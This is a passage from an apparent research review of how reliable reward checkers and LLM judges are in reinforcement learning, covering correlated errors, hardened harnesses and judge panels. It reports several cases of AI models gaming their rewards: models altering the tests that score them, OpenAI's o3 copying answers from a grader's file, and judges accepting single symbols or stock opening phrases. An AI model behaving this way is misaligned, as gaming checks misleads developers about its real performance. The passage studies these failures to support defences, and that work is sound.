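For eight responses, this gives 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7. The correlation was close to zero for answers with written units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A checker that can't read a notation will probably fail on every response that uses it.

This doesn't prove that errors are dependent in the sense that matters for the theorems. Suppose a checker never errs on half of the questions and errs on 70% of the responses to the other half, independently each time. The correlation over all the groups is then 0.54, although no error influences another. Xin points out that shared difficulty could produce the result this way. Xin's calculation also uses the checkers' verdicts and the answer key rather than the human labels from another part of the study, so it may not fully separate a checker's errors from the model's.

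Error rates that vary between questions violate the assumption that one pair of rates holds for a whole dataset, but *Noise-corrected GRPO* allows each prompt to have its own rates. Correlated errors within a group are not necessarily harmful. When Plesner and colleagues inverted all the results in a group together, their models lost less performance than when errors affected single responses. But they drew new errors each time a question came up, whereas a checker that can't read square roots fails on every pass.

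With each of Xin's four checkers, all eight responses received the same reward in about 65% of groups. If every response had the same 26% chance of passing, the expected figure would be 9%. Most of this gap could come from some questions being easier than others, which would happen even with a perfect verifier. GRPO gets no reward signal from these groups, so correlated errors matter mainly in the remaining third.

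### Test harnesses that the model can alter

Decoupled feedback fails completely in the Countdown game because the response contains the test that scores it. The problem can be fixed by isolating the checker, which here means restoring the original test, numbers and target before running the test. The response could then no longer affect how it is scored, and the observed reward would equal the true one.

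Khalifa and colleagues tried less complete measures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to cheating:

| Measure | Cheating | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction not to change the test | below 20% | about 0.40 |
| Strict instruction not to change the test | below 20% | fell to 0 |
| Lower reward if the response cheats | below 20% | kept improving |
| Removing cheating solutions before reinforcement learning | near 0 | about 0.78, the highest |

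In this game, a model can cheat only by altering a file, so a program can assign the lower reward by comparing the returned files with the originals, without access to the right answer. The effect carried over to HumanEval, where the strongest penalty reduced the cheating rate from 38% to 15%.

For more realistic tasks, the best evidence on isolation comes from Thaman's benchmark. In the standard version, the agent can read the grading script and the grader's files, as in many public benchmarks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file, but it found a grader's file that listed the answers and copied them. The hardened version blocks access to such files, protects the grading code, checks intermediate steps and randomises intermediate outputs.

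Hardening reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, averaged over all models. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could usually do the work without the exploits. Protecting the grading process cut exploits by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%.

This supports the idea that developers can restore much of the separation by engineering. But Thaman tested finished models, and training might amplify the exploits that remain. At a rate of 0.8%, 160,000 responses would still include 1,280 exploits that training could reinforce.

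Isolation also does not fix weaknesses in the tests themselves. The programs that returned stored answers to the visible HumanEval tests would pass those tests on any computer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in which an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a wrong repair that passed the tests. In these cases the error depends on what the response contains, not on access to the checker.

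### Judges that read the response

Any response could mislead a language model acting as judge, even one running on a separate computer, because the judge has to read the response to score it. The majority-vote proof fails here because the judge's errors depend on the response it is scoring. The cancellation in decoupled approval also fails, because misleading text raises the score of only the response that contains it.

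Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine language models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, so by the formula above the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

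The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine actual judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent judges, even when they used the correct labels.

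With nine observers, the 2017 theorem allows at most four to ever make an error. Each of these judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, so all nine are corrupt in the theorem's sense. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. The panel also judged ordinary sentences, not responses from a model in training, so the study doesn't show how well a panel would work as a reward.

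Different judges often accept the same wrong responses. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted, on average, 80.6% of wrong responses made of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Even if Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o erred independently, at least two of them would accept such a response about 60% of the time.

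Judges differ greatly in how easily they are fooled, so the choice of judge may offer some protection. Huang and colleagues found that empty or garbled text easily fooled verifiers that reason in writing before they decide, while those that output only a verdict were much more robust. Their training run with a verdict-only verifier showed no reward hacking.

A different kind of check can also supply more independent information than another judge. Gupta and Joshi describe JURY-RL, a method that takes the most common answer in a group and rewards it only if a program can prove it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks when trained with this reward and 35.56 when trained with correct answer keys. Persuasive wording does not affect the proof checker, but each answer must first be translated into a formal statement, and translation mistakes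 can let a wrong answer through. The whole process had a precision of 84.5%.
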